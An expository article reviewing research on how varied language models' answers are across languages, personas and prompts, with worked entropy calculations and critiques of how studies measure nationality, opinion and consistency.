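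The portrayals may still be inaccurate. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that, in both Arabic and English, models' estimates of how norms differ between Algeria and Saudi Arabia were almost unrelated to the differences measured in surveys.

The prompts also differ in more than language. The Chinese and Japanese versions ask for a judgement based on cultural and social *knowledge* rather than *background*, and the Japanese version asks for the model's *own* judgement. In the printed examples, the Chinese persona is a man and the other two are women. Any of these could change a reply, so if answers differ between the three languages, language or culture isn't necessarily the cause.

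### Newer measurements

Wang and colleagues presented their results in November 2025 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, but all four models date from 2024. Studies from 2026 have used other questions and methods, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Wang's.

Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o again, with 50 replies per question instead of three. They varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. Together these changes raised the average entropy by 0.417 nats, or 26% of the maximum for five options. Raising the temperature to 1.5 added only 0.069 nats (4%), and changing the spacing, punctuation and opening words added 0.003. Similarly, personas added more variety to GPT-4o's agreement scores than a higher temperature did.

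Multilingual prompting has also worked with some newer open models. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models and a small DeepSeek model on 282 questions from the World Values Survey. It collected 15 replies to each question and divided the entropy of the replies by the logarithm of the number of options.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | DeepSeek 8B |
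|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.400 | 0.316 | 0.401 | 0.523 |
| English, higher temperature | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.436 | 0.601 |
| English, asking for a novel answer | 0.527 | 0.380 | 0.534 | 0.547 |
| Question in 15 languages | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.461 | 0.672 |
| Reasoning in 15 languages, answer in English | 0.590 | 0.484 | 0.504 | 0.733 |

Asking in 15 languages raised the scores by 0.060 to 0.149. The largest gain is close to those of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 70B on the social rules, which were 0.140 to 0.174. But the scores on agree or disagree questions grew by a factor of at most 1.4, because they started well above zero.

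The higher starting scores don't show that these models' opinions are more varied than those of the 2024 models, since 15 replies can reveal variation that three would miss. For two of the Qwen3 models, adding "Please try to provide a novel answer" in English raised the score more than translating the question did.

The closest evidence on the leading commercial models comes from *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026). It took 450 situations from Social Chemistry 101 in which someone breaks a social rule, and asked people and models how the rule-breaker and any onlookers would feel and react. People's ratings of how strong the emotions would be were spread evenly across the scale. Ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and three smaller open models all had significantly lower entropy. However, these ratings are predictions of other people's reactions and don't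 measure whether a model agrees with a rule.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* collected 33 repeated answers for each question-model pair, which allows a rough comparison of unanimity. All 33 were identical for 82.7% of pairs. Any three of them would be identical at least as often, so the equivalent three-reply score is at most 0.173. That limit is compatible with the 0.048 to 0.076 that the 2024 models scored with paraphrased English prompts, and gives no sign that newer models' answers vary much more when the same question is repeated.

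## What does it show about nationality, ethnicity and region?

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name people in a profession. When they asked only in English, a typical set of 30 names had a normalised entropy of 0.335 for nationality, about as varied as a list divided equally among three nationalities. When they spread the requests over English, Chinese and Japanese, the entropy rose to 0.465, equivalent to about five nationalities. The scores for ethnicity and region also rose, but all three scores depend heavily on how the names are sorted and on whether the people exist.

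### From a request to a score

The requests come from the People Diversity Dataset, which Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*. They took 105 professions from Wikipedia, ranging from archaeologists and dentists to beatboxers and YouTubers, and put them into templates to make requests such as "Can you recommend 10 famous chemists to follow?"

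For each of 105 requests, Wang and colleagues followed the same steps:

1. Collect three replies of ten names each with one prompting method, which gives 30 names.
2. Have a language model label each person's nationality, ethnicity and region, choosing the region from a list of eight.
3. Calculate the entropy of each attribute separately.
4. Divide by the most that 30 names can reach, which is ln 30 = 3.401 nats for nationality and ethnicity and 2.07 nats for the eight regions.
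5. Average the scores over the requests.

Lahoti and colleagues had also used entropy, but they calculated it for each reply, in bits, without dividing by a maximum. They looked up the gender and ethnicity of the people named in a reply in a knowledge graph (a database of facts about people and things). A reply that named nobody, such as "Yes" in answer to "Can you name a few CEOs?", scored 0.

Scoring replies that name no one as zero greatly affects the results. Google's Flan-PaLM 540B named people in only 26% of its ordinary replies, and its average ethnicity entropy was 0.04 bits, or 0.04 ÷ 0.26 = 0.15 bits per reply with names. In the best-scoring method, the model criticised its own answer, wrote several new drafts and voted for one, with worked examples to guide it. With this method, it named people in 96% of replies and averaged 1.08 bits, or 1.13 bits per reply with names. The improvement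 is 27-fold in the published averages but about sevenfold among replies that named anyone.

Some of the remaining gain may come from longer lists. In one printed example, the model's first answer named two CEOs and its final answer named ten, which raises the highest possible entropy from 1 bit to 3.32 bits. Wang and colleagues largely avoid both problems by asking for 30 names every time.

### What the scores amount to

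The table gives GPT-4o's scores for English prompts and for the basic multilingual prompts, with the effective number of categories for each.

| Attribute | Score in English | Score in three languages | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.335 | 0.465 | 3.1 → 4.9 |
| Ethnicity | 0.421 | 0.500 | 4.2 → 5.5 |
| Region | 0.190 | 0.281 | 1.5 → 1.8 |

To get the effective numbers, multiply each score by its divisor and take the exponential. For nationality in English, 0.335 × 3.401 = 1.139 nats, and e^1.139 = 3.1. For region, 0.190 × 2.072 = 0.394 nats, and e^0.394 = 1.5. (Because the scores are averages over many requests, these are geometric means, which are never larger than ordinary averages.)

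The region score rose by 0.091 and the ethnicity score by 0.079, but the effective number of regions grew by 21% and the effective number of ethnicities by 31%. The ranking reverses because the region score divides entropy by a smaller number, so the same change in entropy has a larger effect on it.

The region scores are low. A list of 30 people scores 0.189 if 26 come from one region and 4 from another, and 0.280 if the split is 22 to 8. Multilingual prompting therefore raised the average score by about as much as moving four of the 30 people to the second region would.

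We can also work out how much of the gain in nationality entropy came from reaching new parts of the world. If every country belongs to a single region, then by the chain rule, nationality entropy equals region entropy plus the average entropy of nationalities within each region. Nationality entropy rose by 0.130 × 3.401 = 0.442 nats and region entropy by 0.091 × 2.072 = 0.189 nats. The remaining 0.253 nats of the nationality gain, or 57%, came from a wider spread of countries within regions, as when a Belgian is added to a list that already includes French people.

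### Ten Americans, ten Chinese and ten Japanese

Suppose the multilingual prompts worked in the most obvious way, and the model named ten Americans in English, ten Chinese people in Chinese and ten Japanese people in Japanese. The entropy would be ln 3 = 1.099 nats, and

1.099 ÷ 3.401 = 0.323

This is lower than the 0.335 that GPT-4o scored in English alone. A list with only three nationalities can't score more than 0.323, even if evenly split, so the multilingual answers must usually have included people from other countries.

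An English list can score higher than the three equal groups because a few people from other countries add a lot of entropy. Take 20 Americans, four Britons, two Canadians and one person each from France, Germany, Ireland and Italy:

H = (0.667 × 0.405) + (0.133 × 2.015) + (0.067 × 2.708) + 4 × (0.033 × 3.401) = 1.173 nats

1.173 ÷ 3.401 = 0.345

| 30 names | Nationality score | Region score |
|---|---|---|
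| 20 American, 4 British, 2 Canadian, 4 other Western European | 0.345 | 0.280 |
| 10 American, 10 Chinese, 10 Japanese | 0.323 | 0.307 |

If the labels put North Americans, Europeans and East Asians into one region each, the region scores rank the two lists the other way round, though only narrowly. Most people would probably call the second list more international, and neither score reflects that very well.

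### The same people three times

A model that gives the same ten names in all three replies can't score above

ln 10 ÷ ln 30 = 2.303 ÷ 3.401 = 0.677

even if all ten people come from different countries. Three lists with no names in common can reach 1. Part of any gain could therefore come from less repetition, without any change in which nationalities the model favours.

A hypothetical example shows how large this part could be. Suppose a model picks Americans 60% of the time and people from each of eight other countries 5% of the time. If it draws ten names and uses each one three times, its expected nationality score is 0.321. If it draws 30 names separately, its expected score is 0.397. The difference of 0.076 is more than half of GPT-4o's gain of 0.130. The comparison is extreme because real English replies won't repeat every name and real multilingual replies will repeat some. Publishing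 the number of different people in each set of 30 would show how much repetition there was.

A model can also name more people while still drawing almost all of them from the West. When Shur-Ofry and colleagues added a request for diverse perspectives to their nineteenth-century question, GPT-4 and Gemini named more people, but the share from outside the West rose only from zero to 2–3%. In six other models, combining the same instruction with a higher temperature raised the number of different people from 4.3 to 13.3 and the share of women from 17% to 30%. The entropy of the names rose in both cases, but it doesn't show the region or gender of the people added.

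### How good are the labels?

Wang and colleagues' ethnicity labels are free text, so two words for the same group count as two groups. If the labelling model split every group evenly between two synonyms, such as "White" and "Caucasian", the entropy would rise by ln 2 and the score by 0.693 ÷ 3.401 = 0.204, more than twice the gain of 0.079 from multilingual prompting. Synonyms that appear equally often with every prompting method would distort the comparison less, but names given in Chinese or Japanese may well lead the labelling model to use different words.

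For *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) asked 12 models to brainstorm "diverse user profiles" and collected 10,000 from each. The models described ethnicity in free text, and GPT-4o used 57 different labels while GPT-5 used 1,128. Before comparing the models, the researchers had GPT-5 merge the labels into a small set of categories, which people then checked. Without that step, GPT-5 might have appeared far more varied simply because it describes ethnicity in more detail.

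With the merged labels, they could also measure whether ethnicity predicts occupation. The entropy of ethnicity doesn't capture this, because a set of profiles can include many ethnicities in equal numbers and still give each one a narrow range of jobs. They used Cramér's V, a measure of association, rescaled so that values above 1 are very high. The link between ethnicity and occupation was 0.80 for GPT-4o and 1.37 for GPT-5.

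The region labels come from a fixed set, which prevents synonyms, but the set has no label for South-East Asia or Central Asia, so the labeller has to put an Indonesian or a Kazakh in another region. If it puts Indonesians in East Asia, a list of 15 Japanese and 15 Indonesians scores 0. With a separate region for Indonesians, the same list would score 0.693 ÷ 2.072 = 0.334. If the labeller puts some Indonesians in East Asia and others in South Asia, a list of only Indonesians appears to come from two regions.

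Wang and colleagues made 20 checks for each prompting strategy and found that about 90% of the labels were right. If 18 out of 20 are correct, the Wilson interval for the true accuracy runs from 70% to 97%, so one strategy's labels could be noticeably worse than another's without the checks showing it.

Errors matter most when the true list is uniform. If all 30 people are American and the labeller assigns three of them to three other countries, the counts become 27, 1, 1 and 1, and

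H = (0.9 × 0.105) + 3 × (0.033 × 3.401) = 0.435 nats

0.435 ÷ 3.401 = 0.128

A 10% labelling error rate has raised a uniform list's score from 0 to 0.128, nearly as much as multilingual prompting raised GPT-4o's score. On a list where everyone comes from a different country, errors can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Labelling errors therefore tend to narrow the difference between uniform and varied lists. They could explain a gain from multilingual prompting only if they were more common, or more scattered, in the multilingual answers.

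The scores in the table for nationality, ethnicity and region average 0.315 in English and 0.415 in three languages, but they are easier to interpret separately because the attributes overlap. Someone's nationality usually determines their region and is strong evidence of their ethnicity. Replacing an American with a Nigerian may change all three labels, whereas replacing a white American with a black American changes only ethnicity. The average gives the first change more weight, although nobody has argued that it should.

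### People who don't exist

A model that runs out of real names may invent some. The labeller can still give an invented person a nationality, and entropy counts that label like any other. Suppose a model names 25 real Americans and makes up five people from five other countries. The entropy is

H = (0.833 × 0.182) + 5 × (0.033 × 3.401) = 0.719 nats

0.719 ÷ 3.401 = 0.211

Without the invented people, the score would be 0. Inventing people also helps a model avoid repeating itself, which removes the limit of 0.677. A model is most likely to invent people from places where it can name few real ones, and a diversity prompt often leads it to choose those places.

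Wang and colleagues checked whether the Chinese names a model gave were valid. When they asked in Chinese, 87.6% were valid, compared with 73.3% when they asked in English. This is good evidence for asking in the relevant language, and it suggests that a higher rate of invented names doesn't explain why multilingual prompts score higher than English prompts with cultural cues. But the test covered only one nationality, and the results could be worse for languages with less training text.

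Models also invent people when asked to recall academics. *Remembering Unequally* (2025), a study of how well models recall researchers' co-authors, records a reply that gave five names as an "example answer" and advised the user to verify them. None of the five was a real colleague. The names look Slovenian, Polish and Scandinavian. If a labeller counted three Slovenians, one Pole and one Swede, the reply would still have a normalised entropy of 0.950 ÷ ln 5 = 0.59.

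Invented people can have a realistic mix of backgrounds. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) used a program that guesses ethnicity from surnames to compare authors invented by three models with the people who wrote 1.9 million academic papers. English or Western names were 1.5 to 1.6 times as common among the invented authors, Japanese names 1.4 to 1.6 times, and Korean names 1.4 to 1.8 times. Otherwise, the two groups were broadly similar. A demographic score based on the invented list would look reasonable, but the list would not give real academics more exposure, which was one of Wang and colleagues' reasons for wanting more varied lists.

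The practical remedy is to check that each person named exists and works in the profession, remove the names that fail, and publish the failure rate beside the score. Removing names reduces the number of answers, so the divisor used to normalise the entropy has to change too.

### Celebrated figures in ten languages

Asking a model the same question in more languages doesn't always lead it to name many new people. In *One world, one opinion?*, Goethals and Rhue (2025) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B questions such as "Who is the greatest artist?", combining 15 professions with five adjectives. They asked each model every question five times in each of the ten most widely spoken languages, which gave 11,250 replies.

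In every profession, at least one person appeared in more than two thirds of the replies. Alan Turing appeared in 96.4% of the 750 replies about computer scientists, and Adam Smith in 96.3% of those about economists. Isaac Newton was the most common choice of mathematician in all ten languages. Political figures varied somewhat more, with Gandhi first in six languages, Mao Zedong in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali.

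These percentages are shares of replies, not of names, so we can't use them directly in the entropy formula. Replies about computer scientists contained 4.65 names on average, or about 3,490 in total. Turing accounted for 723 of those names, or 21%. If every reply listed the same five people, each would appear in 100% of replies but make up 20% of the names, and the effective number of people would be 5.

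Goethals and Rhue measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the names that appear are equally common and approaches 1 when a few names account for nearly all the mentions. It was similar for poets (0.85) and economists (0.88), even though the models named 384 different poets and only 85 economists. Their novelty score differs more between the two professions. It is the average surprise of a name in bits, based on the share of all replies that mention that person. Poets scored 3.00 and economists 1.32, which correspond to names that appear in about 13% and 40% of replies (2^−3.00 and 2^−1.32), so changing the language brought in more unusual names for poets than for economists.

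The count of names also had a labelling problem. The software that extracted names from the replies lists "Tim Berners" 314 times and "Lee" 313 times among the leading computer scientists. These are almost certainly two halves of one name, Tim Berners-Lee, split into separate categories as the synonyms for ethnicity were.

The study is compatible with Wang and colleagues' findings. Answers are more likely to agree when a question asks for the greatest person in a field than when it asks for ten names, which leaves room for less famous people. Goethals and Rhue also changed only the language, without telling the model to answer as a speaker of it, and changing the language alone didn't increase variety in Wang and colleagues' preliminary tests either. Language did have some effect, though, as languages with more similar vocabularies tended to produce more similar sets of names, with correlations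 of 0.40 to 0.53 in the three models.

### What would a fair list look like?

A normalised entropy of 1 means that every category has an equal share of the answers, so treating a higher score as better makes equal shares the target. This may be a reasonable aim for regions, but for nationalities it would give Iceland as many names as India.

World population is an alternative. India and China each have a little over a sixth of the world's people, so a list of 30 names would include about five Indians, five Chinese and one American. Even if the other 19 people came from 19 other countries, the entropy would be

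ln 30 − (2 × 5 × ln 5)/30 = 3.401 − 0.536 = 2.865 nats

and the score 0.84. A list with five Americans and five Britons in place of the Indians and Chinese could score the same.

The third possibility is to compare the answers with the profession's actual membership. Few countries have sent many people into space, so a representative list of astronauts would be much less varied than a representative list of nurses. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) similarly compares models' university recommendations with what is available in each country. It also reports that Llama 3.1 8B's recommendations covered 48% of the world's countries, while a Gemma model's covered 17.4%.

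Membership also has problems as a target. It reflects who could afford the training and who was allowed in, so a list that matches it repeats those inequalities. Most of the requests are also for people who are famous, influential or admired, and there is no register of such people to compare the list with.

Researchers don't agree on how varied answers should be, and mostly don't propose a target. Lahoti and colleagues say that defining an "ideal diverse" response is beyond their scope, although they did test whether models name only women when a user asks for female musicians. Shur-Ofry and colleagues chose questions with no "correct" distribution of answers. Goethals and Rhue suggest that more consensus may suit physics and mathematics, and more variety may suit literature and politics. That seems sensible, and it makes a single target for all 105 professions hard to defend.

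Researchers who choose an unequal target need a different measure. For example, a profession might have 60% of its members from country A and 10% each from countries B, C, D and E. The table compares three lists of 30 names by nationality score and by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the profession's mix of nationalities, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Names from A / B / C / D / E | Nationality score | Divergence from membership (nats) |
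|---|---|---|
| 18 / 3 / 3 / 3 / 3 | 0.361 | 0 |
| 6 / 6 / 6 / 6 / 6 | 0.473 | 0.335 |
| 3 / 18 / 3 / 3 / 3 | 0.361 | 0.896 |

The list that matches the profession exactly scores 0.361, close to GPT-4o's English average of 0.335. The even list scores 0.473, close to the multilingual average of 0.465. Multilingual prompting raised the average score, but it would have moved the answers further from the professions' actual membership if most professions were like this one, and closer to it if most were as international as nursing. The published averages are compatible with either case, and finding out which is true would require a breakdown of the names by country for each profession.

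## Does a high score mean that the model expresses many views?

A high score does not necessarily mean that the model expresses many views. A model can get one by answering at random every time, or by answering each prompt consistently but giving different answers to different prompts. Consistent answers that differ by prompt are better evidence of several views, although the wording of the question or a stereotype may have produced them. Pooled entropy combines both kinds of variation, but a researcher with repeated answers to each prompt can separate them.

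### Variation within and between prompts

Suppose a researcher collects the same number of answers under each prompt. Write p for an answer's share under one prompt and p̄ for its share of the pooled answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of one prompt's distribution P from the pooled distribution P̄ is

KL(P‖P̄) = Σ p ln(p ÷ p̄) = −H(P) − Σ p ln p̄

Now average over the prompts. The average of p is p̄, so the last term becomes −Σ p̄ ln p̄, which is the pooled entropy. Rearranging gives

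pooled entropy = average entropy within prompts + average divergence from the pool

Statisticians call the average divergence the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It equals the information that the prompt gives about the answer.

The table shows three models answering one question in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each model agrees two thirds of the time overall, so all three have a pooled entropy of 0.637 nats and a normalised entropy of 0.637 ÷ 0.693 = 0.918.

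| Model | Agreement in English / Chinese / Japanese | Within languages (nats) | Between languages (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses the same weighted coin in every language | 67% / 67% / 67% | 0.637 | 0 |
| Has a fixed answer in each language | 100% / 100% / 0% | 0 | 0.637 |
| Leans one way in each language | 90% / 90% / 20% | 0.384 | 0.253 |

A set of k prompts can add at most ln k nats. The average p̄ includes the term p ÷ k, so it is at least p ÷ k. The ratio p ÷ p̄ is then at most k, and the divergence is at most ln k. For three prompts the limit is ln 3 = 1.099 nats, which they reach only if no two of them ever produce the same answer. On an agree-or-disagree question, three prompts must overlap, so they can add at most the 0.637 nats in the second row.

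GPT-4o's lists of names have a multilingual nationality score of 0.465, which corresponds to an entropy of 1.581 nats. Differences between the three languages can account for at most 1.099 nats of this. The average entropy within a language must therefore be at least 0.483 nats, or about 1.6 effective nationalities.

The agreement scores don't allow this calculation, because Wang and colleagues collected only one answer per language. A single answer has an entropy of 0, so the formula would attribute all the variation to language, even if the model answered at random. With a few answers per language, small-sample bias would still inflate the share attributed to language.

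### Five explanations for a high score

| Explanation | What repeated answers should show | How to test it further |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Variation when the same prompt is repeated | The model also varies on questions with one sensible answer |
| Indifference | Variation when the same prompt is repeated | The model rejects bad options but divides its answers among good ones |
| Sensitivity to wording | Differences between paraphrases in one language | Paraphrases matter as much as translations do |
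| Language-specific views | Steady answers within each language, differences between languages | The differences survive several translations of the question |
| Stereotypes triggered by a persona | Differences between personas in one language | The personas differ more than the real groups do |

To separate wording from language, a researcher needs several wordings in each language and repeated answers to each wording. The same formula then applies twice. Suppose a model agrees 90% and 70% of the time under two English wordings, and 30% and 10% under two Chinese ones. The average entropy within a wording is 0.468 nats. Pooling the wordings gives 80% agreement in English and 20% in Chinese, each with an entropy of 0.500. Pooling the languages gives 50% and 0.693. So

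0.693 = 0.468 (repetition) + 0.032 (wording) + 0.193 (language)

In this example, the prompt's language affects the answers six times as much as its wording, but most of the variation would remain if the researcher repeated a single prompt.

A large difference between personas should be compared with the difference between the people they represent, because the model may exaggerate it. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group agree with a statement. The pooled split is 50/50, and group membership accounts for 0.693 − 0.673 = 0.020 nats of entropy. If a model makes everyone in the first group agree and everyone in the second disagree, the pooled split is the same, but group membership accounts for all 0.693 nats, 34 times as much. Both cases get a perfect normalised score, although the model greatly exaggerates the difference between the groups.

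Some evidence supports this concern. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on variation in models' output, cites evidence that text generated about minority identities is more predictable than other text. If so, each persona from such a group would give answers with low entropy, but a researcher who pooled several of these personas could still report a high score.

### Does changing the language draw out different views?

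Wang and colleagues think so. They argue that models hold knowledge tied to particular languages, and that a prompt in Chinese draws on what the model learned from Chinese text. Their best evidence is about facts. The Chinese names that models gave under the full persona were valid more often when the prompt was in Chinese (97 out of 105) than in English (85), as with the simpler prompts.

Further checks tested whether the models still functioned properly in other languages. On school mathematics problems, multilingual prompting left GPT-4o-mini's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered that of GPT-4o and Llama 70B by about 5%. Even Llama 8B passed the check in which three of the four options were nonsensical.

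These checks make pure noise unlikely, but a model can reject three absurd reasons and still have no steady preference among four reasonable ones. A model that knows the names of Chinese singers may still give answers in Chinese that don't resemble Chinese opinion. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kwok and colleagues in which answers matched those of people from a culture less well when the prompts were in that culture's own language than when they were in English and described the people.

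The English scores somewhat limit how much noise can explain. If GPT-4o had tossed a fair coin on a third of the statements in every language, its replies would have split on 0.33 × 75% = 25% of all statements, close to the 24.7% that the multilingual personas produced. But its replies would have split just as often in English alone, and they actually split on only 7.6% of statements there.

However, a model may answer consistently in English but not in other languages. Suppose Llama 8B had a fixed answer in English and chose between two answers with equal probability in Chinese and Japanese. Its three replies would then disagree 75% of the time. If it did this on 63% of the statements, it would get its score of 0.469 without holding any views in Chinese or Japanese. The mathematics results can't show whether this happened, because they don't include Llama 8B.

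### Eight languages and 5,760 prompts

The most informative study is *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026), in which Labat, Ollion and Yvon collected many answers in each language. They asked whether a multilingual model behaves like one person who speaks several languages or like a collection of people who each speak one. They used 24 questions from the European Values Study, a survey that professional researchers had already translated into Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Each question had five options, usually from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly".

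In each language they tried all 120 orders of the options, both letters and numbers as labels, and three ways of ending the prompt, which makes 720 prompts per language and 5,760 per question. They always took the label with the highest probability as the answer, so none of the variation comes from sampling. They gave ten of the questions to more than thirty open models and the full set to the seven most consistent models.

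The table shows the results for those seven models, converted from bits. The share in the last column is the divergence between languages divided by the pooled entropy.

| Model | Normalised pooled entropy | Between languages (nats) | Share due to language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 0.130 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.62 | 0.191 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.76 | 0.138 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.165 | 13% |
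| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.245 | 20% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.80 | 0.148 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.179 | 14% |

(The paper says that it calculated the language figures on a three-point scale, after merging the two degrees of agreement and of disagreement. But it also prints a normalised version, 2 × information ÷ (answer entropy + language entropy), and this fits only the five-point entropies. For Qwen2.5 72B, the five-point entropy gives 2 × 0.276 ÷ (1.45 + 3) = 0.124, and the three-point entropy gives 0.143. The paper prints 0.12. If the label were right after all, the shares would be 17% to 33%.)

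Either way, all seven models have high pooled entropy, and language accounts for less than half of it. The order of the options alone accounts for about as much as language does. Most of the rest comes from combinations of factors. For example, a particular order may change the answer in Czech but not in French.

The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which has not been instruction-tuned, is a more extreme case. On the ten questions that every model answered, its normalised pooled entropy was 0.98, compared with 0.65 for the instruction-tuned version. Language accounted for less than 1% of the base model's entropy and 16% of the tuned model's. Although the base model scored higher, its distribution of answers differed much less from one language to another.

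Averages hide large differences between questions. In all eight languages, all seven models most often disagreed that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. They were almost as uniform in their support for same-sex parents and their willingness to pay to prevent pollution. Their answers varied more on statements about work and family. When asked whether work should always come first, Llama 3.1 70B most often agreed in two languages, was neutral in three and disagreed in three.

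Labat and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid harm may have led them to give fixed answers on discrimination and the environment but not on other subjects. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also didn't try different wordings within a language, so some of the differences on work and family may come from a translator's choice of words. Their results do show that language-specific answers exist, and that a pooled score is a poor guide to how common they are.

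### Thinking in another language

Xu and Zhang kept the question and the answer in English and changed only the language in which the model reasoned. They did this by starting its reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking" and its answer with an English phrase. The wording of the question never changed, so it can't explain the differences.

One test took 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions and measured the share that differed in substance from the rest.

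| Model | Reasoning in English | One other language (average) | A different language each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 28.6% | 36.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 26.2% | 31.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.0% | 40.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 38.3% | 46.0% | 52.1% |

These are not entropies, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but the comparison is similar. Around half the gain appears when the model reasons in the same foreign language all 15 times. That part can't come from combining different cultures, because only one language is involved. Mixing languages adds the rest. For the DeepSeek model, the best single language reached 52.4%, slightly better than the mixture.

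Answers also varied more when the model reasoned in languages further from English, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. Xu and Zhang measured this distance by comparing the model's internal activity while it reasoned in each language. The result could mean that distant languages lead the model to different ideas, or that it reasons less steadily in languages it knows less well. Average answer quality fell by only one to two points out of 100, which is evidence against outright confusion, but the model could still have been choosing randomly among good answers. Xu and Zhang also found that mixing languages at a temperature of 1 gave about as much variety as English at a temperature of 2, which is not evidence against random choice either.

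Xu and Zhang then applied the method to survey questions and to questions about everyday life in different countries, where each answer option belongs to one or more countries. On the everyday questions, reasoning in 15 languages raised Qwen3 8B's normalised entropy over countries from 0.679 to 0.767. A model that guessed would also spread its answers over many countries. Because Xu and Zhang used each language only once per question, we can't tell from the published scores how much of the spread comes from guessing. They acknowledge that entropy is only a proxy for cultural pluralism.

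### Variety from meaningless text

If cultural knowledge explains the gain from a new language, text with no cultural content should add little. Agrawal and Goyal (2026) tested such text in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, though their aim was to find an easy way to make lists more varied. They gave four models 100 requests for ten items of some kind, such as Hollywood actors or African countries, and repeated each request 100 times. In some runs they put a random word or a sentence such as "The sore enigma pauses eyestrain" in front of the request.

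Entropy rose in every model. For Google's small Gemma 3 4B, a random word raised the effective number of items from 14.4 to 17.9 on requests without a qualifier such as "popular". For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rise was smaller, from 12.6 to 12.9, but still statistically significant. These numbers must come from entropies in bits, because Claude's lists typically contained 16 to 18 different items, too few for its entropy of 3.65 to be in nats. The paper also reports that strings of random letters raise entropy, but its figures for them are identical to those for random words, which may be a copying error.

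Putting the word "giggle" in a prompt changes the probabilities enough to bring up less common African countries, but it doesn't give the model a new perspective on them. A study of languages or personas could therefore include random words as a control, and count only the gain in variety beyond what those words produce.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compares variation within and between simulated people. It tests ten open models, each with 7 billion parameters. In one task, each simulated person was asked twice which colour goes best with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". If one person's two answers differ as much as answers from different people do, the population is one uncertain individual copied many times, rather than a set of distinct individuals who each answer consistently.

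Real people scored 15.8 on the researchers' measure of this difference, and no model scored as high. Models trained on human or AI preferences mostly scored lower than their counterparts without it. Putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question raised the score more than describing a person's race, gender, home town, age and job did.

The formula may explain that last result. As printed, it takes the absolute gap between each person's own variation and the variation across the population, averages the gaps and divides by √2. Suppose each person chooses twice between two colours that are 100 units apart. If everyone tosses a coin each time, half the people give the same colour twice (a distance of 0) and half give both (a distance of 100). The average distance between people is 50, so everyone's gap is 50 and the score is 35.4. The score is also 35.4 if half the people always choose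 one colour and half always choose the other, because everyone's own distance is 0 and the gap is again 50. The measure therefore can't separate noise from real individuality, and scrambled text would raise it by adding noise. Averaging each person's own variation before taking the gap would give 0 for the coin-tossers and 35.4 for the people with fixed choices.

In a second task, which doesn't use this measure, Murthy and colleagues asked people and models which of two animals, or two American politicians, was more similar to a third. They then estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models were well below both figures and showed no increase for politicians, where one would expect distinct individuals to differ.

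### Inconsistency or diversity?

Some researchers want low scores. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) argue in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* that a model can't have a value unless its answers stay similar when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They tested for this consistency with over 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, comparing answers across paraphrases, related questions, multiple-choice and written formats, and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. A model that agrees in English but disagrees in Japanese gets a bad result in their study and a good one in Wang and colleagues'.

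They considered entropy and rejected it for two reasons. To use it, they would have had to reduce each distribution to its top answer. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% under one paraphrase and 49% under another, its top answer changes, and the normalised entropy of the two top answers is 1. A model that moves from 100% to 0% for "agree" gets the same score. Entropy also falls slowly as answers become more alike. When one answer in nine differs from the rest, the normalised entropy is still 0.50.

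Moore and colleagues instead used a variant of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares whole distributions. The ordinary version gives 0.0002 nats for the small change and 0.693 nats for the complete reversal. It equals the between-prompt part of pooled entropy, so the objection about top answers doesn't apply if a researcher has split the pooled score into its between-prompt and within-prompt parts.

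A model that gives two answers equal probability under every paraphrase has a divergence of 0, so a measure based on whole distributions counts it as perfectly consistent. This may help explain why Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than tuned ones, while Labat and colleagues found the opposite. If a base model's probabilities are nearly even, a change of format hardly moves them, and Moore and colleagues' measure counts the model as consistent. The same small change can easily reverse the top answer, which is what Labat and colleagues recorded.

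Moore and colleagues found that the tuned models were much more inconsistent on some topics than on others. Llama 3 changed its answers a great deal on euthanasia and hardly at all on women's rights, and people showed a similar pattern. The researchers acknowledge that inconsistency between related questions isn't always a fault. For example, someone may oppose euthanasia morally and still want it to be legal.

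### When is variety wanted?

Dhingra argues that variation is neither good nor bad until we know what a task is for, and describes four contexts:

- **Facts and reasoning:** the aim is a correct answer, so variation in substance usually means error.
- **Usefulness to the user:** brainstorming, creative writing and open questions benefit from variety.
- **Representation of society:** uniform answers can leave groups out or reduce them to stereotypes, so variety is desirable.
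- **Safety:** a model should refuse dangerous requests however the user phrases them, so uniformity is desirable.

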